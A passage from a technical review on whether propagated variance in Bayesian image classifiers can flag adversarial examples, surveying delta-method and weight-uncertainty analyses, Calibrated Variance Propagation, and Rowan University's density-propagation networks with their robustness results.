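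| Stable distribution propagation with the Jacobian | Activation functions are nearly straight over the spread of their inputs | About one pass per output class | 0.40 |
| Unscented transform on the input | The sigma points represent the input distribution well | 2d passes for d input dimensions | 0.227 |

Diagonal propagation is almost the only practical option for large networks, so Wieczorek and colleagues try to correct its errors. They multiply the variances by learned factors before activation functions and normalisation layers, where the variance affects the mean, and choose the factors that give the best predicted probabilities on a held-out set of examples. Streamlining instead uses a single factor at the output. This multiplies every input's variances by the same amount, so it cannot change which inputs have the largest variances. A detector that sets its threshold from legitimate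 inputs would therefore flag the same images with or without it. Separate factors inside the network can change the ranking, and therefore which images the detector flags.

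## Why would an adversarial input produce a larger variance?

The rules for propagating variance are the same for clean and adversarial inputs, so a detector built on them works only if adversarial examples have some property that raises the propagated variance. Which property could do this depends on whether the variance comes from noise in the input or from uncertain weights.

### Input noise measures local sensitivity

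Suppose the designer adds independent noise $\delta_i$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$ to every pixel of an image x. Let f be one output of the network, and let $g_i=\partial f/\partial x_i$ be its slope with respect to pixel i. If the noise is small, then to first order

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The noise in different pixels is uncorrelated, so the variances of the terms simply add:

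$$\mathrm{Var}[f]\approx\sum_i g_i^2\,s^2=s^2\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The score is therefore the squared length of the gradient, multiplied by a constant that the designer chose, so it measures how steeply the output changes around the image. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) takes the same step to find how input noise affects the explanation of a prediction. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) measures how strongly a network amplifies noise by summing the squared slopes over all outputs. Training on noisy images lowered that sum in every task, so two networks with the same architecture may need quite different alarm thresholds.

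Diagonal propagation gives the squared gradient only approximately, because it ignores the correlations between units that depend on the same pixel.

The gradient also determines how easy an image is to attack. A perturbation of Euclidean length r can change f by at most about $r\lVert\nabla f\rVert$, so a large variance marks an image that someone could attack with a small perturbation. But the detector receives an image that someone may already have attacked, and the gradient need not be larger there than at the original image.

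A variance score based on input noise can detect an attack only if the attack moves the image to a place where the network is steeper. A purely linear classifier has adversarial examples but gives every image the same variance under input noise. A ReLU network is also linear as long as the same units stay on, so an attack that switches few units will barely change a delta-method score.

### Weight uncertainty measures unfamiliar directions

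Now suppose the input is exact and the weights are random. A linear unit computes $z=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and the weights have covariance matrix S. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[z]=\sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,w_j)=x^\top S\,x .$$

The variance of z is large when x points in a direction along which the training data left the weights poorly determined. For example, if a corner pixel of a handwritten digit is 0 (black) in every training image, its weight always multiplies zero. The data then provide no evidence about that weight, so its variance stays at the value the designer assumed before training. If that value is 1, an attack that lightens 100 such pixels by 0.1 each adds 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the variance of z. These pixels add nothing to the variance when they are black.

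For a nonlinear network, the same formula holds to first order with x replaced by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If S comes from the curvature of the training loss, *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) interprets the variance as a measure of how far the prediction at x would move if the training set contained one more example at x with a shifted target. Many training examples resemble a familiar image, so adding one more would hardly change the prediction.

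Whether a practical method can detect an unfamiliar direction depends on which weight covariances it keeps. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in training, so the data determine the sum of their two weights but not the difference. If each weight has variance 0.505 and their covariance is −0.495, the variance of the weighted sum is 0.02 for the familiar input (1, 1) and 2 for the unfamiliar input (1, −1). A method that discards the covariance gives 1.01 for both. This is a serious weakness for detection, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and an adversarial pattern can break that similarity without making any single pixel unusual.

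The variance also depends on the size of x. Doubling every input value quadruples $x^\top Sx$ without changing the direction of x, so a bright, ordinary image can have a larger variance than a dim, unusual one.

### Near a boundary, or away from the data

Two hypotheses could explain why adversarial inputs would raise these scores. The boundary hypothesis is that adversarial examples lie close to the border between two classes, because an attacker who wants a small change stops soon after the label flips. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) relies on the related fact that predictive entropy, which measures how evenly a network divides its probability among the classes, rises as an input approaches the boundary.

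The off-data hypothesis is that adversarial examples lie outside the region that natural images occupy. Researchers often describe this region as a manifold, a thin curved surface in the space of possible pixel values. Feinman and colleagues argue that changing an image along the manifold would change what it depicts. Because an adversarial change leaves the depicted object the same, they reason that it must push the image off the manifold.

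They distinguish three situations. The altered image may lie far from the training images of its new, wrong class, in which case a measure of distance should detect it. It may lie close to those images and to the decision boundary, in which case they expect uncertainty to help. Or it may lie close to those images but far from the boundary, in a region that the network wrongly assigns to that class, and then neither measure is likely to help.

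Feinman and colleagues tested this by comparing each adversarial image with its original. They measured the variance of the class probabilities across dropout samples, and the density of training images of the predicted class around the image's activations in the last hidden layer. They ran one version of BIM that stopped at the first misclassification and another that continued well past it.

| Attack | MNIST: sampled variance rose | MNIST: density fell | CIFAR-10: sampled variance rose | CIFAR-10: density fell |
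|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM, stopped at first misclassification | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM, continued well past it | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

The continued BIM attack on CIFAR-10 distinguishes between the two hypotheses. It moved nearly all of the images to regions with fewer training examples, as the off-data hypothesis predicts, but the variance rose for only 4.0% of them. Moving away from the training data was therefore not enough to raise the variance. Whether the attack stopped near the decision boundary mattered much more.

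*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) compares two uncertainty scores, predictive entropy and mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual dropout runs, so it is large when the runs are each confident but disagree. Smith and Gal moved gradually from one digit to another in two ways. Blending the pixels produces images unlike any real digit, while blending the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise and reconstruct images, produces ambiguous but natural-looking digits. Entropy rose along both routes, but mutual information peaked only along the pixel blend, so it better separated unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones.

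Their derivation also shows that the variance of the sampled class probabilities is, up to a constant, the leading term in the series expansion of mutual information. This may explain why Feinman and colleagues' score worked at all.

Smith and Gal then tried to detect attacks on a large network that classifies images of cats and dogs. Against the weaker of two BIM attacks, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.728. The entropy of the same dropout network's predictions reached only 0.071, because its predictions were usually more confident on adversarial images than on ordinary ones. Against the single-step fast gradient attack, mutual information reached only 0.557.

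They also found regions far from any training digit where a dropout network confidently classified nonsense images, one of them as a 2. They suggest that dropout represents only part of the range of weights that would fit the data. Analytic propagation would not fix this, because it computes the variance of whatever weight distribution it is given. If that distribution is too narrow, even an accurate formula will produce a low variance.

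### Why a confident mistake can look certain

The fall in variance for strong attacks has a simple mathematical cause when a detector reads its score from class probabilities. In a two-class network, the probability is p = S(z), where z is the logit and S is the sigmoid. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the delta method gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[p]\approx\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[z].$$

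The sigmoid is steepest at p = 0.5, on the boundary, and nearly flat when the network is confident.

| Probability p | Slope p(1 − p) | Factor on the logit variance | Reduction compared with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | about 8 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 | about 640 times |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | about 63,000 times |

An attacker who drives the wrong class to p = 0.99 can therefore raise the logit variance a hundredfold and still get a lower score than an ordinary image at p = 0.5. Legitimate images usually get confident predictions too, so a high p does not make the attack stand out. A softmax over many classes also flattens as the probability of one class approaches 1.

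The factor of 640 holds when the logit variance is small. When it is large, the delta method is a poor approximation. Take a Gaussian logit with variance 10. If its mean is 4.6, which corresponds to p = 0.99, the delta method gives a probability variance of 0.001, while the exact value is 0.043. If its mean is 0, the delta method gives 0.625, which is impossible because a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. The exact value is 0.140, only about 3 times the exact value in the confident case. Exact moments can therefore recover much of the signal if the logit variance is already large.

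A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so once the average predicted probability is 0.99, no method, sampled or analytic, can correctly report a variance above 0.0099. Smith and Gal point out a similar limit for mutual information, which can never exceed predictive entropy. An attack that makes the average prediction confident therefore also makes the mutual information small.

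A designer can avoid this compression by reading the variance from the logits, but the boundary hypothesis then explains much less, because neither $s^2\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2$ nor $x^\top Sx$ depends on how close z is to zero. For instance, if one image's leading class is ahead by 1 with a gradient of length 2, and another's is ahead by 10 with a gradient of length 20, both images are about 0.5 from the boundary, but the second has 100 times the variance.

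The remaining explanations are the off-data hypothesis and the effect of activation size. An attack that causes a very confident mistake often does so by producing large activations in the last hidden layer. When the weights are uncertain, each squared activation multiplies a weight variance, so the logit variance may rise while the probability variance falls. A clear, legitimate image can also produce large activations, so a detector that relied on this effect would risk flagging the easiest images.

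### Uncertainty that rises and then drops

If variance depends partly on distance from the decision boundary, it should rise as an attack approaches the boundary and fall once the attack has gone well past it. *Bayesian Hypernetworks* (Krueger, Huang et al., 2017) treats it as established that model uncertainty "increases and then drops" as the perturbation grows. It credits two earlier papers, both of which estimated uncertainty by sampling. The evidence in those papers is more mixed than this summary suggests.

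Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, attacked networks trained on MNIST and averaged 10 dropout runs per image. Under an untargeted FGSM attack, they report that uncertainty kept increasing as the images moved away from the data. Under a targeted attack that turned other digits into zeros, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 small steps and became confident once the altered digits looked like zeros. That confidence is reasonable, since a person might also call the image a zero.

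The other paper is Louizos and Welling (2017), *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, which introduced a more flexible distribution over weights. On MNIST, FGSM reduced their network's accuracy almost to chance, but the entropy of its predictions rose almost to the maximum. Dropout was more accurate under attack but overconfident, giving its top class an average probability above 0.7. When they repeated the test on five classes of CIFAR-10, every method was overconfident. They suggest that the larger number of input dimensions makes attacks harder to recognise, and call for further investigation.

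Krueger and colleagues used one network to generate random weights for another, which they then attacked with FGSM on MNIST. As the attack grew larger, two measures of disagreement between weight samples rose strongly for these networks, but not for dropout. How disagreement changes with attack size therefore depends on the weight distribution as well as the attack.

The continued BIM attack of Feinman and colleagues is the clearest evidence that a variance detector could fail. Its CIFAR-10 images kept their original content, unlike the digits that turned into zeros, yet their sampled variance fell below that of the originals in almost every case. A detector that flags only high variance would tend to miss them. Also flagging unusually low variance might catch some, but the variance must pass through the normal range as it falls, and an attacker could stop there.

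### Amplification at a few layers

More recently, in *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to an attack inside the network. They compared original images with altered versions, measuring the average squared difference between each pair's activations at every stage of the network. They then divided each stage's difference by the previous stage's to calculate its growth. For each step, they set an upper bound at the mean growth under harmless alterations (cropping, flipping and random noise) plus three standard deviations.

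Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 3.57% of pairs with harmless alterations exceeded the bound at one step or more, compared with 87.51% of pairs with attacks. On average, the step with the most growth accounted for 70% of the total. This was usually the last step, into the logits, on CIFAR-10, and usually the first step in two ImageNet networks. The pattern was weaker for stronger attacks. About 24% of Carlini-Wagner images and 20% of AutoAttack images stayed within the bound at every step.

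A network can amplify an attack only if it is steep in the direction of the attack, which supports part of the argument for propagated variance. But propagated variance under input noise adds up the steepness in all directions. For example, if a layer has 1,000 input directions and preserves the size of a change in any of them, independent noise of variance $s^2$ in each direction gives a total output variance of $1{,}000s^2$. If the layer instead stretches one direction tenfold, the total becomes $999s^2+100s^2=1{,}099s^2$. This is only about 10% higher, although the layer multiplies the squared size of an attack along that direction by 100.

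Yun and colleagues measured growth between an original image and its attacked version, and they added their random noise to originals. These experiments did not measure the effect of noise around the attacked image, which is what the propagated variance of an adversarial example describes. A deployed detector also has no original to compare with, so they built their detector from other scores that need only one image.

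### Spread across images is a different quantity

*Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. The paper computes each image's average activation, called its feature mean, and then the variance of the feature means across a set of images. Its proposition is that this variance becomes smaller, with high probability, when an attacker alters the whole set. In measurements on CIFAR-10, the feature means did draw closer together as PGD took more steps. The network tested had undergone adversarial training, which means its training included attacked images.

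The proof assumes that every adversarial image is a weighted average of the clean images, meaning that it lies inside their convex hull. Averaging pulls values together, so the spread shrinks. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attack leaves the overall average unchanged, and they argue for the "high probability" from an extreme case in which endless attack steps shrink all the images to a single point. They offer the convex-hull assumption for networks that already have some robustness, and it can fail even for simple attacks. If a corner pixel is black in every clean digit, it is also black in every weighted average, so an attack that lightens it takes the image outside the hull.

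The assumption is also in some tension with the off-data hypothesis, though both can be true. For example, an equal blend of a 3 and a 7 lies inside the convex hull of the digit images but looks like neither digit.

Even if the proposition holds, it implies nothing about the propagated variance of a single image. Suppose three images have feature means of 2, 4 and 6, and an attack changes them to 3, 4 and 5. The variance across the set falls from 2.67 to 0.67. Each image's propagated variance could still rise from 0.1 to 0.5, or fall, because it describes how much that image's activation would change under different noise or weights. A detector that receives one image at a time also cannot compute the variance across the set.

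Wang and colleagues also expect a third quantity, the variance among the activations within one image, to shrink on average. This quantity also differs from propagated variance, but it could affect propagated variance in a transformer. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the activations, so a smaller spread magnifies the incoming variance. Under the rule that Wieczorek and colleagues use, an average incoming variance of 0.5 becomes 0.33 if the spread of the means is 1, but stays at 0.5 if an attack has reduced that spread to 0.5. The attack would then raise the propagated variance by half without increasing the uncertainty that entered the layer.

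## How accurate is the propagated variance in deep networks?

The accuracy of a propagated variance depends mostly on which correlations the method keeps and how many layers the variance passes through. In small networks with full covariance matrices, the propagated variance comes within about 2% of the Monte Carlo value. With diagonal propagation in a deep network, it can be less than a tenth of that value. A detector can still work with such an underestimate if the error is the same for every input, because detection depends only on which inputs have the larger variances.

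### How errors build up

Each layer computes its mean and variance from those of the previous layer, so errors multiply. Over 12 layers, a rule that keeps 80% of the true variance at each layer leaves only 7% of it at the output, while a rule that overstates the variance by 20% at each layer gives almost nine times the true value.

*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives a small example of each source of error. In the example for ignored correlations, a network copies one input with variance 1 into m hidden units and then averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. Diagonal propagation treats the copies as independent and gives 1/m, which is 0.01 for 100 units. Average pooling and attention also average units, though less strongly correlated ones.

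Linearising a layer can greatly overestimate its output variance. Suppose a sine function is applied to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The tangent line at 0 has slope 1, so the delta method gives an output variance of 4. The true variance is about 0.5, because sine stays between −1 and 1.

Even when the mean and variance of a layer's activations are exact, the variance propagated to the next layer can be wrong if those activations are far from Gaussian. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The second unit always outputs 0, so its true variance is zero. But the method treats the first unit's output as a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. If the second unit's output is then multiplied by a weight of 10, the method gives a variance of 2.2.

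Kuang and Lin also prove that, with smooth activation functions, full covariances and a small input variance, the error of exact moments shrinks with the square of that variance. The error of linearisation generally shrinks only in proportion to the variance. These rates hold at every layer, but the constant in the error bound depends on the weights and can grow with depth. The theorem does not cover ReLU or diagonal propagation.

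In transformers, the variance can also become too large. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) describes two ways to propagate variance through attention. One treats both the attention weights and the values as uncertain, but their variances then multiply, and the total can grow quickly with the number of layers. The paper therefore uses the other, which treats the attention weights as certain, as most methods for transformers do.

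### Comparisons with Monte Carlo sampling

Wright and colleagues, who keep full covariances, report the closest agreement between analytic and sampled variance. They added Gaussian noise to the input of networks with fixed weights and compared their formula with 75,000 random runs, repeating this 200 times for each network. In networks of four and eight layers with randomly chosen weights, the sampled variance was on average 0.7% to 1.6% higher than the analytic one. In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the difference was 0.1% to 0.9%, depending on the logit. An earlier method, which approximates the whole network by a simpler one, underestimated the variance, with sampled values 38% to 73% higher on MNIST.

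The drawback is that every layer needs a covariance matrix. The fully connected test networks had 100 units per layer, so each matrix had 10,000 entries. A layer with 100,000 activations, which is ordinary for an image classifier, would need 10 billion.

Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, are less optimistic about networks with random weights. They write that errors compound with depth, and that five layers are enough to distort the output distribution significantly in deterministic variational inference, the 2019 method of Wu and colleagues. They also trained a small network on 30 points from a noisy sine curve, leaving out inputs between −1 and 1. Wu's method and Wright's both matched Monte Carlo sampling where there were training data, but their 99% intervals were too narrow in the gap.

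Only one layer of this network was random, and its units were independent, so exact moments give the correct variance for each raw output. The Gaussian methods got the shape of the distribution wrong, especially in the tails, but that error would not affect a detector that thresholds the variance. In a network with several random layers, though, the wrong shape at one layer leads to a wrong variance at the next.

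In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) approximated the variance that dropout sampling produces. They started with the variance that dropout adds to each activation and propagated it to the output, using tangent lines to approximate the activation functions. Feinman and colleagues used the same kind of variance, estimated by sampling, to detect attacks, so the quality of the approximation affects how far their results apply to propagated variance.

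Postels and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer on nine small regression datasets, keeping the full covariance. Their method took 0.06 seconds, while 10,000 dropout samples took 3.3 to 5.1 seconds. On one dataset of house prices, the analytic pass took about as long as 175 samples and gave a more accurate standard deviation than even 500 samples did.

The result was very different in Bayesian SegNet, a deep network that labels every pixel of a street scene. This test used diagonal propagation, and several of the network's dropout layers were far from the output. The average absolute difference between the analytic variance and the variance of 50 samples was 93.7% of the average sampled variance. The paper describes the analytic variances as much lower than the sampled ones, so they were probably around 6% as large on average.

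Nevertheless, the two methods produced similar uncertainty maps. When Postels and colleagues sorted the pixels by uncertainty, the rate of wrong labels rose similarly for both methods. They conclude that the missing covariances mainly change the overall size of the variance. This is encouraging, but both methods assigned most of the uncertainty to the edges of objects, which even a crude score might do. The comparison also ranks pixels, whereas an adversarial-example detector has to rank whole images.

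The approximation was much better when dropout came just before the output. In a network that estimates depth from a single photograph, the gap between the propagated and sampled variances shrank as the number of samples grew, which means much of it was sampling noise. A small gap remained because the network ends in a sigmoid, which the method replaces with a tangent line.

### Calibrated Variance Propagation

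In June 2026 Wieczorek and colleagues introduced Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP) for deep transformers and convolutional networks. It uses diagonal propagation and exact moments, and adds fitted correction factors and a new rule for normalisation layers.

Streamlining, the earlier method for large networks, measures the spread of the activations in a normalisation layer from their means alone, while CVP adds the average variance of the units. Without that term, the layer divides by too small a number, which makes both the variance and the size of the means too large. Wieczorek and colleagues compared the two rules with 4,000 random draws and found that Streamlining's error grew with the incoming variance, while CVP's stayed negligible. They found that CVP had the same advantage on activations from trained transformers. These tests covered one layer at a time, so they do not show how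 close the final variance is to the sampled variance.

The correction factors, one for each key layer and one for the logits, adjust for the remaining errors. Wieczorek and colleagues fit them in ten passes through the held-out examples, and some of the fitted values are extreme. For BEiT-3, a model that processes images and text together, the logit factor was above 100 on one task and below 0.1 on another. The factors are fitted to improve class probabilities, not to match Monte Carlo sampling, so they may also compensate for a network that is generally overconfident. CVP's variance is therefore better treated as a score than as a measurement of the network's actual variance.

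CVP took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one sampled pass, and it roughly doubles the memory of a forward pass. The running time depends on how much of the network is random. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.35 milliseconds for Streamlining in a vision transformer where only layers in the last two blocks had random weights, compared with 3.74 for an ordinary pass and about 200 for sampling. When Wieczorek and colleagues ran Streamlining on their own networks, it took 2.0 to 2.6 times as long as one sampled pass.

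Wieczorek and colleagues tested CVP mainly on selective prediction, in which a model may abstain on the inputs it is least certain about. The table gives coverage at 0.5% risk, which is the largest percentage of inputs a model can answer while getting at most 0.5% of those answers wrong. The NLVR2 task is to determine whether a sentence is true of a pair of images, and the VQAv2 task is to answer questions about photographs. ViLT is another model for images and text. The "mean network" replaces each random weight with its mean.

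| Task and model | Mean network | Four samples | Streamlining | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 39.2 | 44.9 | 36.7 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10, very small ViT | 16.8 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 20.2 |
| NLVR2, BEiT-3 | 8.5 | 14.0 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| VQAv2, BEiT-3 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 17.3 |
| VQAv2, ViLT | 2.4 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 10.8 |

CVP has the highest coverage in every row, but on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 its lead over Streamlining is within the variation between training runs. With ViLT, coverage rises from 2.6% to 10.8%, which is far outside that variation. The rise from 8.2% to 14.6% on NLVR2 is less certain, because both figures have standard errors above 2 points. The NLVR2 evidence is stronger at a permitted error rate of 1%, where coverage rises from 14.4% to 23.5%. CVP is usually about as good as using four samples and takes less compute.

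### Why Streamlining did not improve the ranking

Selective prediction depends on how a model ranks its inputs by confidence. If the model must abstain on half its inputs, its performance depends on whether its mistakes fall in the less confident half, not on the exact confidence values. Streamlining's single correction factor cannot change the order of the variances.

The order of the images' confidences also stays almost the same. Suppose a two-class network gives one image a logit with mean 4 and variance 10, and another a logit with mean 2 and variance 1. Under the usual sigmoid approximation, their confidences are 86% and 84%. Multiplying both variances by ten lowers the confidences to 65% and 71%, which reverses their order. Such reversals require a large factor and two images whose confidences were already close.

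The single factor can't be the whole explanation. When Wieczorek and colleagues gave Streamlining a separate factor for each layer, its average coverage over the six tasks rose only from 15.4% to 15.6%. CVP reached 19.1% in the same comparison. Its coverage fell to 16.3% with Streamlining's normalisation rule, 17.4% with tangent lines, and 16.6% with a single factor at the output. The propagation rules and the factors seem to work together. CVP's rules let the variance change the means throughout the network, so the factors can usefully adjust those means. In Streamlining, the means up to the logits are those of the mean network, whatever the variance is.

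Exact moments are not always better, though. On MNIST, Li, Klasson and colleagues got 97.6% accuracy with tangent lines and 94.9% with exact moments, and calibration was also far better with tangent lines. They had estimated the weight variances after ordinary training, so the network had not been trained with shifted means. The networks in the CVP experiments, by contrast, had random weights during training.

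### What a detector needs

An analytic variance that is 94% too small on every image does not harm detection, as long as the designer also sets the threshold from analytic variances. The AUROC would not change. A threshold set from sampled variances would fail, because hardly any analytic variance would reach it.

Variance errors harm detection when they differ from image to image, because they can then change how images rank by variance. In Wright and colleagues' MNIST comparison, the sampled variance of one logit was on average 1.73 times the analytic variance from an earlier method, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the tests. The average error would not affect a detector, but the scatter could reverse the order of two images whose true variances differ by 10 or 20%. For the same logit, Wright and colleagues' own method had a mean ratio of 1.006 and a standard deviation of 0.006,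 so it would preserve nearly all such orderings.

CVP's gains are only indirect evidence that it would help detect adversarial examples. They concern mistakes on ordinary images, and the model abstained based on its confidence, which combines the mean and variance of the logits. Attacks can make wrong answers extremely confident, as Kalita and Singh's PGD results showed for softmax confidence. The factors could even make a detector worse, because they change how much each layer contributes to the final variance and were fitted without attacked images.

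Neither the comparisons with Monte Carlo sampling nor the tests of selective prediction used adversarial examples. Wright and colleagues mention attacks as a motivation, but their experiments used random noise. Postels and colleagues withheld some classes from training, and Li, Klasson and colleagues tested rotated digits and unfamiliar datasets and examined the sensitivity of individual pixels. Wieczorek and colleagues leave even out-of-distribution detection to future work. These experiments therefore don't show whether the approximation error is the same on attacked images as on clean ones, as it would need to be for a detector's ranking to hold.

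## What did density-propagation networks detect?

The fullest attempt to flag images by their propagated variance came from Dimah Dera, Giuseppina Carannante, Nidhal Bouaynaya, Ghulam Rasool and colleagues, a group centred on Rowan University. Between 2019 and 2022 they built Bayesian image classifiers that propagate a mean and a covariance during both training and testing, and flagged images whose output variance was high. The variance comes from uncertainty in the weights, and the networks treat the input image as exact. In a test on blurred, fogged and otherwise corrupted images, the method flagged most of the misclassified ones, but the published detection rates don't cover adversarial images.

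### Training with the variance in the loss

The first version appeared in 2019, when Dera, Rasool and Bouaynaya (2019), in *Extended Variational Inference for Propagating Uncertainty in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave every filter a Gaussian distribution instead of fixed weights. Other Bayesian networks of the time drew one random set of weights for each training pass. This one carries the mean and covariance through every layer, so the training loss can use both. For a single output with mean μ, variance v and correct value y, the data part of the loss is, apart from a constant,

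$$\tfrac12\log v+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2v}.$$

The second term divides the squared error by the variance v, so a wrong answer adds less to the loss if the network also gives it a large variance. The first term penalises large variances everywhere. Suppose the correct class has label 1 and the network gives it 0.1. The loss is 38.2 if v = 0.01 and only 0.4 if v = 0.81. If the network gives the correct class 0.99 instead, the smaller variance has the lower loss, −2.3 compared with −0.1. The best v is always the squared error, so training pushes the network towards large variances on the kinds of image it gets wrong, which dropout training does not do.

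The rest of the loss keeps the weight distribution close to a standard Gaussian. For n weights with mean vector m and a shared variance σ², it is

$$\tfrac12\left(\lVert m\rVert^2+n\sigma^2-n-n\log\sigma^2\right),$$

which is smallest when the means are 0 and the variance is 1. Weights that the data don't determine therefore drift towards a variance of 1.

In practice the weight distribution is very simple. *PremiUm-CNN* (Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2021) learns one variance per filter and one per output class, which adds 202 parameters to a network with 25,280. All 25 weights in a 5 × 5 filter then have the same variance and no covariance, so the first layer's variance at each position is σ² times the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch. Because this variance depends only on the patch's brightness, the first layer can't detect unfamiliar directions in the input, such as a broken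 correlation between neighbouring pixels. Detecting these is what makes weight uncertainty attractive in theory, and any sensitivity to them has to come from later layers.

The group produced three variants, which differ in how they pass the distribution through an activation function:

- exVDP, the 2019 method under a later name, uses the delta method, so its variance is fully analytic.
- unVDP applies the unscented transform at each activation layer. A 24 × 24 feature map has 576 values and needs 1,152 sigma points. This variance, too, is the same on every run.
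- enVDP draws random activations from the propagated Gaussian, applies the activation function to each and takes the mean and covariance of the results.

*Robust learning via ensemble density propagation in deep neural networks* (Carannante, Dera and colleagues, 2020) introduced enVDP, which runs the network only once. It estimates variance by sampling inside the activation layers, with 1,000 draws for MNIST, and calculates it with formulas in the linear layers.

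All three keep the covariances between positions within a feature map but treat different feature maps as independent at the last layer. The network handles max-pooling more crudely, keeping the mean and variance of the unit with the largest mean as if that unit were certain to have the largest value. For two independent units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, this gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while the exact values are 0.56 and 0.68.

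The covariance matrices make these networks slow. On MNIST, exVDP took 0.012 seconds per image and unVDP 0.026, compared with 0.0002 for an ordinary network. The ordinary network could run about 60 times in the time exVDP takes for one pass, so these networks lack the speed advantage over Monte Carlo sampling that diagonal propagation has.

### Resistance to noise and attacks

Much of the group's work concerns robustness, meaning how often the label stays correct under attack. On MNIST, an FGSM attack of size 0.2 left an ordinary network with 14.7% accuracy and Bayes by Backprop, a Bayesian neural network trained by sampling, with 45.9%. The exVDP network kept 84.4% and the unVDP network 84.9%. At size 0.3, exVDP kept 51.6% and unVDP 66.1%. In the 2020 experiments, enVDP was slightly more accurate than the original exVDP at size 0.2, with 83% against 81%.

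Dera and colleagues also attacked deeper CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, trying to make them classify each attacked image as "cat". The table gives accuracy in percent at the highest attack level, which is about 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| exVDP, 11 layers | 91.8 | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| unVDP, 11 layers | 91.7 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Dropout network | 91.7 | 56.9 | 42.9 |
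| Density-propagation ResNet | 90.0 | 79.1 | 69.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet | 91.1 | 47.5 | 13.8 |

PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the ordinary ResNet but hardly any more to exVDP and unVDP. Either these two networks are close to linear around each image, or their gradients were less useful for constructing the attack. Dera and colleagues checked for the second possibility, known as gradient masking, by comparing white-box with black-box attacks, and concluded that there was none.

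They hypothesize that "logit squeezing" explains the robustness. As the attack on the MNIST networks grew stronger, the logits of exVDP and unVDP became smaller, which earlier research had linked to robustness. They acknowledge that small logits can also produce gradient masking. If the hypothesis is right, it also affects how to interpret the variance, because smaller logits mean less confident predictions, which by themselves raise the variance of a softmax output.

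### How the average variance responds

*PremiUm-CNN*'s main evidence for detection is a set of curves that plot the average output variance over all 10,000 MNIST test images against perturbation strength. The horizontal axis is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, so weaker perturbations are further right. At 20 dB the image has 100 times the power of the perturbation, at 12 dB about 16 times, and at 7.5 dB less than 6 times.

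On almost clean images, the average variance was about 2.4 for exVDP and 1.8 for unVDP. Under attacks with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 7.5 dB or less, it was at least 5 for both. As the SNR fell, the variance rose faster for attacks than for Gaussian noise. The rise was visible only below about 20 dB for exVDP under attack, and below about 12 dB for exVDP under Gaussian noise and for unVDP under either.

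The average squared pixel value in MNIST is about 0.11, so if the SNR is a simple ratio of average powers, 7.5 dB corresponds to an FGSM attack that changes each pixel by about 0.14 of the full range, 12 dB to 0.08 and 20 dB to 0.03. A change of 0.14 is plainly visible. At 0.1 the networks still classified about 97% of the attacked digits correctly, so most of the attacks that left the variance low had also failed to change the label. On MNIST, the variance seems to reflect whether the network is wrong more than whether the image was attacked, as one would expect from the loss.

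The CIFAR-10 results are less reassuring. The average variance started to rise at about 25 dB, close to 8/255 by the same conversion, but an attack of about 4/255 had already cut exVDP's accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. Although the conversion is rough, the comparison suggests that many attacks succeed before the average variance rises.

An average also doesn't show how many images have a high variance. If the variance rose from 2.4 to 54 for 5% of the MNIST images and stayed at 2.4 for the rest, the average would be about 5, and a threshold of 5 would catch one attacked image in 20. If the variance of every image rose to just above 5, the average would be nearly the same, but the threshold would catch them all. *PremiUm-CNN* gives some idea of the spread by shading the standard deviation around its curves, but calculating a detection rate requires knowing how much the clean and attacked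 scores overlap.

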